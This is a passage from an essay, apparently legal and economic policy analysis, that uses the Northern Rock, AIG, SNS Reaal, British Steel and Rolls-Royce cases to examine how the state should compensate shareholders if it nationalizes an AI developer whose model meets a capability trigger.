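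The weakest part of the valuation is its assumption that £27bn of mortgages would have been sold suddenly. If the Bank of England had never lent anything, Northern Rock would have gone into administration in September 2007 owing the same money to depositors and bondholders. An administrator would not have had to sell a third of its mortgages in a day, so the assumption probably went further than the High Court's reasoning required. Without that assumption, the shareholders might still have received nothing, because creditors who have to wait for their money are owed interest before shareholders are paid. Caldwell put that interest at £7bn by the end of 2013, even after the assumed repayment to the Bank of England.

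### What the Treasury got back

In 2010 the government split Northern Rock in two. It put £1.4bn into a new bank, which took over the deposits and some of the better mortgages. It sold this bank to Virgin Money at the start of 2012 for £747m, plus possible further payments. The other business, which stayed with the government, kept most of the old mortgages and collected the repayments. By 2019 it had repaid its government loans in full, and the state sold what was left of it in 2021.

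Whether taxpayers made a profit depends on the return they should have earned on the money they lent. In 2012 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, estimated that taxpayers would lose about £2bn after accounting for how long their money was tied up. But in 2015 the American investment firm Cerberus bought £13bn of Northern Rock's mortgages for about £280m more than their book value.

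The good result in 2015 is weak evidence of what a private buyer would have paid in February 2008, and so weak evidence against Caldwell's 15% discount. The buyers in 2015 had seven more years of information and could borrow cheaply, and the state had paid to hold the mortgages through the crisis. The result is better evidence for the shareholders' complaint that the state kept the entire benefit of waiting. A law could have given them part of any profit left after the state had recovered its money with a proper return, but the British law did not.

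### AIG

The American government left shareholders with something when it rescued the insurer AIG. On Friday, September 12, 2008, AIG thought it needed $13bn to $18bn. By the end of the weekend it needed more than $75bn. The following Tuesday the Federal Reserve offered an $85bn loan and demanded 79.9% of the company's equity. The government also replaced the chief executive. AIG's directors accepted with one vote against, since the alternative was bankruptcy. The government paid $500,000 for its stake, on top of the promise to lend. A legal advocacy group that supported the shareholders stressed that no other company borrowing from the Federal Reserve in the crisis had to hand over equity in this way (WLF, 2017).

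Starr International, a large shareholder controlled by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued the government for more than $20bn on behalf of itself and other shareholders, more than 274,000 of whom joined. In 2015, after a 37-day trial, the Court of Federal Claims found that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to demand the shares, which made taking them an "illegal exaction". But the judge, Thomas Wheeler, awarded no damages, because the shares would have been worthless without the loan.

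Wheeler therefore reached much the same result as the British valuation, although no statute required him to assume that there had been no public support. He relied on the usual American principle that compensation depends on what the owner has lost.

How much the shareholders lost, if anything, depends on what the outcome is compared with. Suppose AIG would have been worth $25bn if it had received the loan without giving up any shares. Compared with bankruptcy, the shareholders gained about $5bn, because they kept 20.1% of a company that would otherwise have been worthless to them, but compared with the same loan on lawful terms, they lost about $20bn. The government could argue that it would never have lent without the shares and that nobody could have made it lend. But if bankruptcy is always the comparison, the government can attach any unlawful condition to a rescue without owing the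 shareholders compensation.

On appeal, the Federal Circuit ruled in *Starr International Company v. US* (2017) that the shareholders had no right to bring the claim. The harm came from AIG issuing new shares to the government, so the claim belonged to AIG, whose directors had refused to sue. The court set aside Wheeler's finding that the demand was illegal, without deciding whether he was right. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*. AIG repaid the loan with about $6.7bn in interest and fees, and the government made at least another $17.6bn from selling its shares.

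The ruling also matters outside rescues. Each shareholder would have a direct claim if the government seized Firm F's existing shares. But if the government made Firm F issue new shares to the Treasury, as the Sanders bill would, it could use the ruling to argue that only the company may sue. A board that opposed the levy would presumably sue, but one the government had already filled with its own directors might not.

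### SNS Reaal

A Dutch case shows what can happen when judges have more freedom to set the price. SNS Reaal was a bank and insurer with heavy losses on property loans. On February 1, 2013, the state nationalized it, taking both its shares and its subordinated bonds, which are repaid only after the company's ordinary creditors. The finance minister offered nothing for the shares or the bonds, on the basis that the company would otherwise have gone bankrupt.

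In July 2013 the Enterprise Chamber, a specialist court in Amsterdam, found that the minister had not shown that zero was the right price. It later relied on experts to value what the state had taken. In February 2021 it set the compensation at about €805m, all of it for subordinated debt, and valued the shares at zero.

The investors won compensation after being offered nothing, but the decision did not help shareholders, because creditors have the first claim on any value left in a failing company. The case also took eight years, compared with a little over five for the domestic litigation over Northern Rock.

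### British Steel

Britain is now having a similar argument with a Chinese company. Jingye bought British Steel in March 2020 for about £53m, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese owner of British Steel seeks compensation after state takeover* (2026). In April 2025, when Jingye was planning to close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, Parliament gave ministers emergency powers to keep them running. Jingye still owned the company, but the government controlled the works and paid for raw materials.

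In March 2026 a minister promised an independent assessment of what compensation, "if any", Jingye should get once that intervention ended (Parallel Parliament's *Jingye Group* (2026)). The state took ownership on July 16, a day after a new nationalization Act became law (Railway Pro's *British Steel enters public ownership to safeguard UK steel industry* (2026)). According to Westminster Brief's *British Steel*, a minister told the House of Commons that the government would appoint a valuer in the autumn, and that the compensation "could be nil" because the company had been losing money for some time. The House of Lords had amended the bill so that the valuer would also take account of environmental and safety liabilities, which can only lower the compensation.

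Jingye calls this an offer of "virtually zero". The company said in a statement that it had made British Steel profitable within a year of buying it and had invested heavily since (quoted in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization*, 2026). Jingye has also begun consultations under Britain's investment treaty with China, which can lead to arbitration. *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment* (Arnoldi, 2026) reports that in late August the company was still demanding compensation for all its losses.

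The government has a good argument that a loss-making steelworks with expensive liabilities is worth little without public money. But Jingye wanted to close the furnaces, and the state stopped it. A valuer who leaves out the state's spending since April 2025 should also leave out the losses Jingye would have avoided by closing the furnaces. Similarly, if the government forced an AI developer to keep an unprofitable model running for the army, the valuer should not count the resulting losses as a reason to pay shareholders less.

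### What would count as support for an AI developer

The state's support for Northern Rock was easy to identify because it came as loans and guarantees. The 2008 Act defined financial assistance to include both, along with indemnities and transactions that amount to lending. It also covered a guarantee the chancellor had announced but not yet put in place. Governments help AI developers in many other ways, so a trigger law that required the valuer to ignore "state support" without defining it would cause years of litigation.

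| Help from the state | Should the valuer leave out its effect? |
|---|---|
| Loan or guarantee on terms no private lender would offer | Yes |
| Contract at the price a private customer would pay | No |
| Contract at a higher price | Only the excess |
| Licence or permit open to any company that meets the rules | No |
| Priority access to scarce chips, by government order | Partly, if competitors could not get it |
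| Export controls that leave more chips for all American buyers | No |

A government guarantee is the closest parallel to Northern Rock. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could help finance the company's chips, though she soon said OpenAI was not asking for one. Suppose Firm F has to refinance $100bn of debt and is worth $1,000bn with a government guarantee.

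If private lenders would have charged 9% and the guarantee lowers the rate to 5%, Firm F saves $4bn a year. Over ten years, at a discount rate of 10%, the saving is worth about $25bn, so a valuer who left out the guarantee would price the company at about $975bn.

If no private lender would have lent at any price, the valuer might have to assume that Firm F had failed. Its chips, buildings and cash would yield $300bn, leaving shareholders with $200bn after the debt was repaid. The same guarantee could therefore reduce the compensation by $25bn or $800bn, depending on whether a private lender would have lent to the firm.

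An American court might award more than $200bn. A company in Chapter 11, the usual procedure for reorganizing a bankrupt business, can keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. A buyer would probably pay a lot for a developer with a leading model, even one with too much debt. Congress could copy the British assumption that the company is not a going concern, but a court could still award more if the owners had actually lost more.

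State contracts are different because the state gets something for its money. The valuer would leave out only what the state pays above a private customer's price, as with the state's emergency demand. If the Pentagon pays $10bn a year for work that a bank would buy for $8bn, the valuer would leave out $2bn a year. Secret military work may have no private equivalent to compare it with.

A firm's permits raise the same difficulty as the Fuller family's grazing permits. If the valuer left out everything the state could have refused, almost any regulated business would be worth nothing to its owners. But the High Court judges were talking about public money, and the Act's definition was about lending, so neither dealt with permits.

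Chips are an intermediate case. If the government ordered Nvidia to supply Firm F before its rivals, Firm F would still pay for the chips, but it would get priority that no competitor could buy. A valuer could try to estimate what Firm F would have paid for that priority and deduct it. This would reduce the valuation much less than assuming that Firm F had no chips.

None of this would justify paying Firm F's shareholders only the pre-trigger value. The firm's value rose from $1,000bn to $1,800bn because its own engineers built a better model, and on the facts assumed so far they used private money. If they had trained the model in a data center that only the state would finance, the state could claim part of the rise. Even then, lenders normally get interest and perhaps some shares, as in AIG's case, and leave the rest to the shareholders.

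A government might also be tempted to create the dependence itself. It could frighten off private lenders with talk of a takeover, offer a guarantee when the company ran short of money, and then value the company as if the guarantee did not exist. The European Court of Human Rights noted that Northern Rock's shareholders had not shown that the state caused the bank's problems, so shareholders who could show this would have a better case. In the United States, such shareholders could also argue that courts valuing the company must disregard any fall in its value caused by the threat of a taking.

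If accepting a guarantee could cost shareholders most of their compensation, a developer would have good reason to refuse one until it was desperate. A trigger law could avoid this by deducting only the measurable value of the help from compensation, and assuming failure only for companies that would have failed without it. The state could also refuse to lend, let the company go bankrupt and buy the business out of bankruptcy, as Britain did with Rolls-Royce in 1971.

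## Buying a failed company from its receiver: Rolls-Royce in 1971

When a company has run out of money, the state can buy its business like any other buyer instead of expropriating the shareholders. Under the British procedure of 1971, lenders with a claim on the company's assets could appoint a receiver, who took control and sold what he could. He repaid those lenders first, then other creditors. Shareholders got whatever was left, often nothing. A state that buys from a receiver owes them no compensation because it takes nothing from them, but the price it pays still affects what they receive.

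### An engine sold at a loss

In 1968 Rolls-Royce agreed to supply the American aircraft maker Lockheed with a new jet engine, the RB211, for its TriStar airliner. It promised 540 engines at a fixed price of £350,000 each, with penalties for late delivery. It expected to spend £65m to launch the engine, and the government agreed to contribute up to £47m. The chancellor, Anthony Barber, later told the House of Commons how far the costs had risen, in a debate recorded in Hansard, Parliament's official record.

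| | Estimate in November 1970 | Estimate in February 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of launching the engine | £135m | £170m |
| Cost of producing one engine | £410,000 | £460,000 |
| Loss on each engine sold | £60,000 | £110,000 |
| Loss on 540 engines | £32m | £59m |

In November the government had offered up to £42m more and the banks £18m, but by February that was not nearly enough. The company needed another £35m for the launch and about £60m to cover losses on production, and it faced claims of about £50m even if the engines were only six months late. Together these came to about £145m.

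On February 4 the directors asked the trustees for the secured lenders to appoint a receiver. The directors expected the losses to exceed the company's net tangible assets, according to Hansard (1971). The trustees appointed Rupert Nicholson, an accountant.

### Taking the engines and leaving the debts

The government needed the engine business because many Royal Air Force planes could not fly without it. Barber did not want to buy the shares, since the state would then have owned a company that still had to honor the Lockheed contract. The state could instead buy only the assets and leave the debts with the company. The Liberal leader, Jeremy Thorpe, thought this came "perilously close to using a legal device to avoid paying one's debts".

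Parliament passed the *Rolls-Royce (Purchase) Act 1971* within two weeks. The Act is less than a page long and lets ministers spend public money on buying any part of the business and running it. It gives them no power to force a sale and sets no formula for the price.

The government then set up its own company, Rolls-Royce (1971) Ltd. On March 2 it paid the receiver £20m for the old company's patents (Hansard (1971)). An MP had warned a few days earlier that American creditors might seize them (Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1971)). On March 17 the two sides agreed that the state would pay a "fair price". If they couldn't negotiate one, an independent expert would set a binding price. They had not yet settled exactly which assets the state was buying (Hansard (1971)). The new company was selling engines by early April and took over the business in May.

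Meanwhile the receiver abandoned the Lockheed contract, and the new company negotiated another on better terms. Lockheed had good reason to agree, because it would have struggled to fit a different engine to the TriStar. *The Engineer*, a trade magazine quoted in Hansard (1972), reported that the RB211 would cost £100m less than under the old contract.

### £170m asked, £35m offered

Two years after the collapse, the receiver and the state's company had still not agreed on a price. The receiver wanted £165m to £170m and the company was offering about £35m, according to press reports that the Derby MP Phillip Whitehead cited in Hansard (1973). Ministers would not confirm either figure and refused to intervene, although the state owned the buyer and would have to provide the money.

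The dispute went to the expert, W. E. Parker, with a High Court judge deciding points of law. In June 1973, partway through the hearing, the two sides settled at £87.5m. The state had already paid £30m of this, and in July it paid the balance with interest, after deducting advance payments on the RB211. Parker called the price "reasonable and fair to both sides", according to Hansard (1973).

The final figure was two and a half times the reported offer and about half of what the receiver had reportedly asked for. The same deal settled many other claims between the two sides, so the figure is not a pure valuation.

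### What creditors and shareholders received

Suppliers and other trade creditors had about 7,500 claims, worth some £75m. By February 1973 they had received only about 15% of the amounts the receiver's side had agreed. Some of the parts they had delivered before the collapse had gone into engines sold by the new state-owned company. The government said the parts had become the old company's property on delivery, so the new company would pay the receiver for them and the suppliers had to wait with the other creditors. The suppliers had no representative of their own in the price talks, although the receiver was supposed to consider their interests (Hansard (1971)).

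Shareholders did better than almost anyone had expected. They eventually received 64.5p a share, according to Accountancy Age's *Obituary* of Nicholson. Since shareholders are paid last, the creditors had presumably been paid in full. Nicholson raised £350m before costs, and the state's payment would have been about a quarter of that. Whitehead had warned that shareholders would get nothing if the engine business sold for only £35m.

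But shareholders who received 64.5p a share still lost heavily. One widow wrote to the Labour politician Tony Benn that her husband had left her 1,500 ordinary shares worth £3,500, or £2.33 each. At 64.5p they would have brought her £967.50, years later. About 9,500 employees held special workers' shares, which Rolls-Royce had promised to buy back at any time. It stopped doing so in November 1970, when ordinary shareholders could still sell on the market (Hansard (1973)). Employees of an unlisted AI developer could also find themselves unable to sell, because they can often sell their shares only when the company arranges it.

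The RB211 proved very valuable. Rolls-Royce built its later Trent engines on the same three-shaft design. The state sold the company to the public in 1987, and by January 2000 Rolls-Royce had 27% of new orders for engines on wide-body airliners, compared with 21% for its American rival Pratt & Whitney (Lazonick and Prencipe, 2002, *Corporate Governance, Innovation, and Competitive Performance in the Commercial Turbofan Industry*). The old shareholders had no stake in that success, but the state and later investors had paid for most of the development in between.

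### One buyer and one seller

The government was the receiver's only realistic buyer for the engine business. On the day of the collapse, the minister responsible ruled out handing it over entirely to foreign interests, and few British companies could have afforded it. If the talks with the government had failed, the receiver might have had to close the factories and sell the machines. Thorpe worried about the price because the government would be "the only buyers".

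Several motor companies, including foreign ones, wanted the car business, according to NZPA-Reuter's *New Rolls company*. The receiver instead sold the business's shares to the public in 1973, at a value of about £38m.

The government could not easily abandon the purchase either. Besides the Royal Air Force, some 80 other air forces and 200 airlines used Rolls-Royce engines and needed spare parts. A receiver who had threatened to stop making those parts could have asked for far more than the business would have earned a private owner. An American court setting compensation for a taking would exclude value that comes only from the government's urgent need, but a seller can ask for it in an ordinary sale.

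After the agreement of March 1971, the state could no longer insist on scrap value, and the receiver could no longer hold back engines. Delay then favoured the state, because it had the business while the creditors were short of money. However, the state had to pay interest for as long as it waited.

### An AI developer that runs out of money

Rolls-Royce failed after promising to deliver engines for less than they cost to make. An AI developer could fail in a similar way by promising to rent more computing power than its customers will pay for.

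In the United States the case would probably go through Chapter 11 bankruptcy. The company's managers usually stay in charge, but a judge has to approve a sale of the whole business. The company can abandon unwanted contracts, and the other party can then claim damages alongside the ordinary creditors. If the buyer wants to keep a contract, somebody has to pay the arrears on it. In 2009 General Motors used Chapter 11 to sell its main business to a new company in which the US Treasury took about 61%, and the old shareholders received nothing.

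Suppose Firm F runs out of cash. It owes $100bn to secured lenders and $50bn to suppliers, and it has agreed to rent $500bn of computing power over several years. A buyer wants none of those rental contracts. The data-center owners find other customers for much of the capacity but still lose $200bn, so the suppliers and data-center owners together have claims of $250bn.

| Price the state pays | Secured lenders | Suppliers and data-center owners | Shareholders |
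|---|---|---|---|
| $200bn | $100bn | $100bn (40% of their claims) | Nothing |
| $300bn | $100bn | $200bn (80%) | Nothing |
| $400bn | $100bn | $250bn (100%) | $50bn |
| $500bn | $100bn | $250bn (100%) | $150bn |

Once the creditors have been paid in full, every further dollar goes to the shareholders. Raising the price by a quarter, from $400bn to $500bn, triples what the shareholders get.

If a large developer failed, the whole industry would probably be in trouble, and the data-center owners might find few other customers. If the owners lost $400bn instead of $200bn, the claims would total $550bn and the shareholders would get nothing even at a price of $500bn.

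The state would want to keep much of the computing power, since the models are useless without it. It could try to negotiate lower rents with the data-center owners, as the new Rolls-Royce renegotiated its engine contract with Lockheed, and the owners might accept if their buildings would otherwise be empty. It would also want to secure the model weights early, much as Britain bought the patents first, because the weights may be stored on machines owned by suppliers the developer has not paid.

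Unlike in 1971, other technology companies would probably bid for a leading model and the people who built it, so the price could be competitive. But the government might block those bids on security or antitrust grounds. It would then have made itself the only buyer, and creditors would have a good case for asking an independent expert to set the price.

AI models also lose value much faster than jet engines. If a better model appears within months, creditors can't hold out for two years, and a valuer who starts two years later will be pricing a model that hardly anyone still uses.

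### The proposal to nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic if markets reject them

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders propose a rescue of this kind. The article appeared in the *Guardian* in August and on Schneier's website. They think the companies may never make lasting profits, because models are expensive to train and go out of date within months, while Chinese and open-source competitors give similar ones away. They argue that if the companies collapse, the government should turn their research into something like a national laboratory and run their computing as a public utility.

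Schneier and Sanders don't suggest a price. They want civil-service pay for the staff and no "golden parachute" for executives or investors. They also don't mention creditors, who would be paid before the shareholders and whose claims could be enormous.

Their condition is also less clear than it looks, because markets can reject a company without bankrupting it. If Firm F's shares fell from $100 to $10, the company would still be worth $100bn, and nobody would have to sell it as long as it could pay its debts. A state that seized it then would still have to compensate the shareholders, though for a tenth of the earlier amount. The cheap purchase they seem to have in mind requires the company to be insolvent.

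A crash looks further off than it did in August, now that Anthropic's shares trade well above their offer price. If one comes, the article's argument that the companies are "too valuable to let die" would help the creditors, because a buyer who has said so in public will find it hard to abandon the purchase.

### A healthy company that meets the trigger

None of this works for a developer that is doing well. When Firm F's new model meets the trigger, the company is worth $1,800bn and pays its bills on time, so it has no receiver and its board has no need to sell. Its shareholders would lose the company because its engineers had succeeded, whereas Rolls-Royce's shareholders received little because their company had signed a ruinous contract and its creditors came first.

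The state wouldn't save money by taking Firm F's assets without its debts either, because it would owe compensation for the assets. So the Rolls-Royce case is a model for settling a price after the state has taken control, but it doesn't justify a low price.

### When fear of a takeover causes the failure

The two situations could overlap if talk of a takeover frightened off a healthy developer's lenders and the state then bought the business cheaply out of bankruptcy. The shareholders would say the state had caused the failure and profited from it.

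Labour politicians said something similar about Rolls-Royce. Benn accused the Conservative government of holding back the £42m as "a calculated political decision", to show that it would not support failing companies. Ministers replied that the money had always depended on a report by outside accountants, and that the directors themselves had decided the company could not go on. *The Times* reported that the best legal opinion in the City of London was that the money did not depend on the report and the government was bound to pay. Banks had renewed their loans partly because they believed the government would pay.

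The evidence favors the government on the main issue, because Rolls-Royce had a further £145m to find and would probably have failed even with the £42m. The government's critics could point out that Lockheed later agreed to better terms, but nobody knows whether it would have done so without the bankruptcy. If the promise was unconditional, though, the government broke a contract on which other people had relied.

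With an AI developer, much would depend on what lenders expected the state to buy. Suppose Firm F is worth $1,000bn and has to renew a $100bn loan. If the lenders expect the state to buy all the shares at a fair price, they have little to fear, because the debt stays with a company the state now owns. If they expect the state to take the assets cheaply and leave the debts behind, they will want their money back at once, which may make the company fail. A developer that pays its bills by selling new shares is more exposed, because its investors lose whenever the state is expected to pay a low price.

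After such a failure, the shareholders would first have to persuade a court that the purchase was really a taking, and then show that the lenders would otherwise have renewed the loan. Evidence that a bank had withdrawn a written offer the day after a minister's speech would help, as would evidence that rivals with similar finances had gone on borrowing at normal rates. The American rule on losses caused by the threat of a taking might not cover casual remarks by officials.

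The threat would often be only part of the reason a firm failed. Suppose Firm F would have had a 30% chance of renewing its loan if officials had kept quiet. It would have been worth $1,000bn with the loan renewed and $400bn without it, so a buyer would have paid about $580bn for it (0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 400). If the state bought it out of bankruptcy for $400bn, the threat caused a loss of $180bn. Any creditors still unpaid would have first claim on compensation for that loss.

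## Whether paying the pre-trigger value is fair

A healthy developer that meets the trigger has no creditors demanding payment and no government loan to repay, so the state needs a reason other than the company's weakness to pay shareholders less than the company is worth. Supporters of a pre-trigger price offer several reasons. But the law would also change the value of the shares long before any model met the trigger, and the size of that change would depend on which pre-trigger price the law used.

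### What each rule does to the share price today

Before anyone expected a takeover, investors valued Firm F at $1,000bn because they saw an 80% chance that it would be worth $800bn and a 20% chance that it would be worth $1,800bn. Suppose Congress then passes a law requiring the state to buy the company if a model meets the trigger within the year. Ignoring interest and risk aversion, the shares are now worth 80% of $800bn plus 20% of whatever the state will pay.

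If the state will pay the trigger-date value of $1,800bn, the total is still $1,000bn and the law leaves the share price alone.

If the law fixes the payment for the shares at $1,000bn, their total value before the law, that value falls to 0.8 × 800 + 0.2 × 1,000 = $840bn. Each share drops from $100 to $84 on the day the law passes, although the state has taken nothing and probably never will.

A third rule would pay the market price just before the trigger. It looks like the second rule, but the payment now depends on the share price while the share price depends on the payment. Investors who expect $1,000bn will value the company at $840bn. At that price the state would owe only $840bn, so they will go down to $808bn, then to about $802bn, and so on. The price V settles where it agrees with itself:

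V = 0.8 × 800 + 0.2V, so 0.8V = 640 and V = 800.

The $800bn is exactly what Firm F is worth if its models miss the trigger. The owners therefore lose the whole gain from success as soon as the law passes, and a higher chance of success doesn't help them. With a 90% chance of meeting the trigger, the company would be worth $1,700bn without the law and still only $800bn with it. If investors were certain of success, the equation would reduce to V = V, which any price satisfies.

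American investors might doubt that the rule would hold up, since a court can award more than Congress offers. If they thought there was a 50% chance that a court would award $1,800bn instead, the price would settle at about $911bn.

### When meeting the trigger makes a company worth less

The same rules can overpay shareholders. Suppose another law already bars a company that has met the trigger from selling its new models, so Firm F would then be worth only $500bn in private hands. Without a takeover law, its value today is 0.8 × 800 + 0.2 × 500 = $740bn. The table shows what happens to both versions of the company once the takeover law passes.

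| What the state pays | Worth $1,800bn past the trigger: payment | Share value after the law | Worth $500bn past the trigger: payment | Share value after the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger-date value | $1,800bn | $1,000bn | $500bn | $740bn |
| Price from before the law | $1,000bn | $840bn | $740bn | $788bn |
| Market price just before the trigger | $800bn | $800bn | $800bn | $800bn |

Under the third rule, the state would pay $800bn for a company worth $500bn. The shareholders would gain $60bn on the day the law passed, because the law would in effect make taxpayers insure their shares.

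The overpayments and underpayments do not balance out. If the law allows a takeover but does not require one, the government can leave the $500bn company under its sales ban and buy the $1,800bn one. It would have to overpay only if the law obliged it to act.

Share prices can also move before a law exists. On November 5, 2026, two days after the Democrats won the midterm elections, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index were on course to lose more than $2tn of market value in a day. Nvidia fell 9%. Investors worried that the new Congress would slow the building of data centers, but they also had doubts about financing and returns, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). If a trigger law used the share price from the day before the final vote, the expectation that it would pass would probably have lowered that price already. The law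 would need to use an earlier date, as Britain did for its aircraft companies.

### No reward for crossing a danger line

The most natural defense of a pre-trigger price goes like this:

1. The trigger marks a capability that the law treats as a danger to the public.
2. Under trigger-date pricing, shareholders get more money because their company's model has that capability.
3. Nobody should profit from creating a danger that the public then has to deal with.
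4. The state should therefore leave the gain out of the price.

The third step is convincing when a factory owner starts polluting and asks for money to stop, but less so for lawful research in which the same ability is both useful and dangerous. A model that finds software flaws for attackers also finds them for banks, and much of Firm F's $1,800bn value comes from the banks' business.

Economists call a version of this argument the harm-benefit rule, under which the state pays when it takes property to provide a benefit but not when it acts to prevent a harm. Miceli and Segerson (2007), in *Private Property, Public Use, and Just Compensation*, point out that the rule has no economic content on its own, because anyone can describe a lost benefit as a harm, or a harm as a lost benefit. They credit the economist William Fischel with one way around this, which is to base the standard on what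 owners can reasonably expect to do with their property. The state then owes nothing for stopping behavior that falls below the standard. Releasing a weapon-building model to the public would surely fall below it, but training one and restricting access to it might not.

The state can also ban the release without buying anything, and a ban alone probably requires no payment. If it then runs the model, it gains a benefit as well as preventing a harm.

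The argument doesn't support paying $1,000bn either. Shareholders end up with $800bn if their company doesn't reach the trigger, so a payment of $1,000bn would still reward shareholders for reaching it. Only a payment of $800bn or less would remove the reward.

A low price also gives managers a strong reason to play down test results. If a model has met the trigger, Firm F is worth $1,800bn until somebody notices and $1,000bn afterwards. Supporters can answer that inspections and heavy penalties would deal with concealment. They might, but the company's engineers will usually know first, and under trigger-date pricing the shareholders would lose no money from an honest report.

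### Risk that the share price leaves out

A second argument starts from people who never bought a share. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A researcher who resigned from the company accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*

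Share prices reflect very little of that risk, because shareholders can lose only what they paid and a bankrupt company can't pay all its victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring AI developers, discusses how insolvency limits what victims can recover through the courts and so distorts the companies' incentives. If the public bears most of the risk while the owners collect all the profit, part of the $1,800bn is a subsidy from the public, and the state should not have to buy it back.

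Some invented figures show how large that part could be. If Firm F's new model has a 1% chance of causing $50,000bn of damage, the expected damage is $500bn. The shareholders have only $1,800bn to lose, so the share price allows for about $18bn of it. If the company had to cover the whole risk, it would be worth about $1,320bn.

This is a good reason for deducting something, and probably the state's best argument, but it doesn't justify any particular pre-trigger price. The company would be worth about $836bn if the chance of disaster were 2%, and about $1,752bn if it were 0.1%, and nobody can estimate the chance well enough to choose between them. The $1,000bn price has the same flaw as the $1,800bn one, because it includes a 20% chance of the same uninsured profits.

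Shareholders can add that a chemical company's owners also have limited liability, and the state doesn't ask for a discount when it takes their plant. If Congress wants developers to bear the risk, it can require them to insure against it, at least up to what insurers will cover. The cost of insurance would then lower the share price, making any later takeover cheaper without a special rule.

### Who made the model valuable?

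Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the public created the companies' value. The companies trained their models on books, artwork, computer code and conversations from millions of people, mostly without asking or paying. He also argues that the public should share in the wealth whenever a public resource produces it, as Norwegians and Alaskans do with oil. If both claims are right, the state could keep some of Firm F's gain on the public's behalf.

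Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors behind the Sanders levy, make a similar case for it in the LPE Project article. They call the levy corrective justice because it would partly make up for labor and data that the companies took. They say the models would be worthless without the public's data.

Somin replies in The Volokh Conspiracy that almost everything people produce depends on earlier knowledge, including houses, refrigerators and his own writing on democracy, which draws on ideas from ancient Greece. If the government could take AI companies on that ground, he argues, it could take nearly anything. If a company did use stolen work, he writes, the victims should sue it for damages, because handing the company to the government would only move the illegal profit to a new holder.

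The professors' side can answer that an AI developer has copied actual works, unlike a builder who only uses old ideas about arches. Somebody who wrote a few hundred of the billions of pages in a training set could never sensibly sue, so a public fund might be the only practical way to pay such people.

But Sanders's premises support a tax on the whole industry much better than they support a pre-trigger price. The public's writing also went into Firm F's older models and its rivals' models. Under a pre-trigger rule, the public would collect $800bn if Firm F met the trigger, but nothing if it just missed, and nothing from a rival that trained its models on the same books. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes state ownership in any form and prefers broad-based taxes or general regulation.

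The oil comparison is also weak because Norway's state owned the oil before anyone drilled for it, and it pays its share of the costs in the fields where it holds a direct stake. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says an advantage of the bill is that the companies, not the government, would bear any fall in value. Paying a pre-trigger price is just as one-sided, since the state buys only if the research succeeds.

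It also matters which public made the contribution. Sanders speaks of the knowledge of mankind, but if the US Treasury saves $800bn, a novelist in Lagos gets none of it. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) compares how much AI profit different countries could turn into public revenue, and explicitly does not claim that the state hosting or taxing a company has "the sole moral entitlement to globally produced value".

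Somin's positive argument is that AI developers "make important new contributions" of their own. Applied to Firm F, the argument is that the company's staff and private investors produced the new model, and people may keep what their lawful work and money produce. If the state takes the model, it should therefore pay for the model's value. The legal rule on the government's own demand gives a similar result, because it excludes only the value that this demand creates.

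Critics can object that the shareholders didn't do the work. Somebody who bought Firm F shares from another investor last week gave the company neither labor nor money. The same is true of almost everyone who buys shares in a listed company, but the people who funded the research did so partly because they could later sell their shares to such buyers at a price that included the chance of success.

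The payment doesn't need a deduction because a rival might have built the same model three months later. Firm F may well have contributed only a short lead, but buyers already pay less for a lead they expect to be short.

### Who should bear the cost of a public benefit?

If the takeover protects everybody, then arguably everybody should pay for it. The legal authority for this is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Armstrong v. United States* (1960).

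The Rice Shipbuilding Corporation agreed to build 11 personnel boats for the Navy. It defaulted, and the government took ten unfinished hulls and the materials on hand, as the contract allowed, and moved them to naval shipyards in other states. Rice had not paid its suppliers. Under Maine law the suppliers had liens on the hulls and materials, so they could have had that property seized to cover what Rice owed. Nobody can seize the federal government's property, so the liens became useless when the government took the boats.

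Six justices held that the government had taken the liens and had to pay for them. Justice Black wrote that the Takings Clause is meant to stop the government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that in fairness the whole public should carry. The three dissenters thought the government had only exercised its ordinary power to make contracts and acquire property.

The suppliers still had to show what their liens were worth. Rice had spent about $198,000 on the work, and the government had a prior claim for roughly $141,000 it had advanced, so something might have been left for the suppliers. The Court sent the case back for a valuation.

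For Firm F, the dispute is over who should bear the $800bn difference between the pre-trigger and trigger-date values. Split among the roughly 340 million people in the United States, it comes to about $2,350 each. If the shareholders bear it alone, someone with 100 shares loses $8,000 and someone with 10,000 shares loses $800,000, while people who own no shares get the same protection without paying.

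The government's best reply is that Firm F's shareholders own the company that built the dangerous model and hoped to profit from it, whereas the suppliers in Maine had merely delivered materials to a company that failed. Justice Black's sentence doesn't help to decide which burdens are public. Full payment would also be unfair, because people with no shares would pay higher taxes so that shareholders, who are richer on average, could receive another $800bn.

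That reply works quite well for the cost of keeping a dangerous product off the market, but badly for a model that the state keeps using. The Court stressed that the government was the "direct, positive beneficiary" of the suppliers' loss, and the Pentagon would be one too if it ran Firm F's model.

Low prices may also lead to too many takeovers. Miceli and Segerson discuss the possibility that governments count only what they pay and overlook what owners lose. A government that could buy an $1,800bn company for $1,000bn would have a reason to find that a model had met the trigger, even if the evidence was weak. Low compensation also makes investors reluctant to fund AI developers, while full compensation can encourage them to put too much money into a business that the state may take.

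In *Armstrong*, the government also argued that its contract with Rice had always given it an option on the boats, so the suppliers' liens were subject to that option. The Court rejected this because the suppliers weren't parties to the contract. It also refused to treat the boats as public property merely because the government expected to own them eventually. A trigger law resembles an option on Firm F, but a statute, unlike a contract, applies to everyone, so the government could fairly make the argument against people who bought their shares after the law passed.

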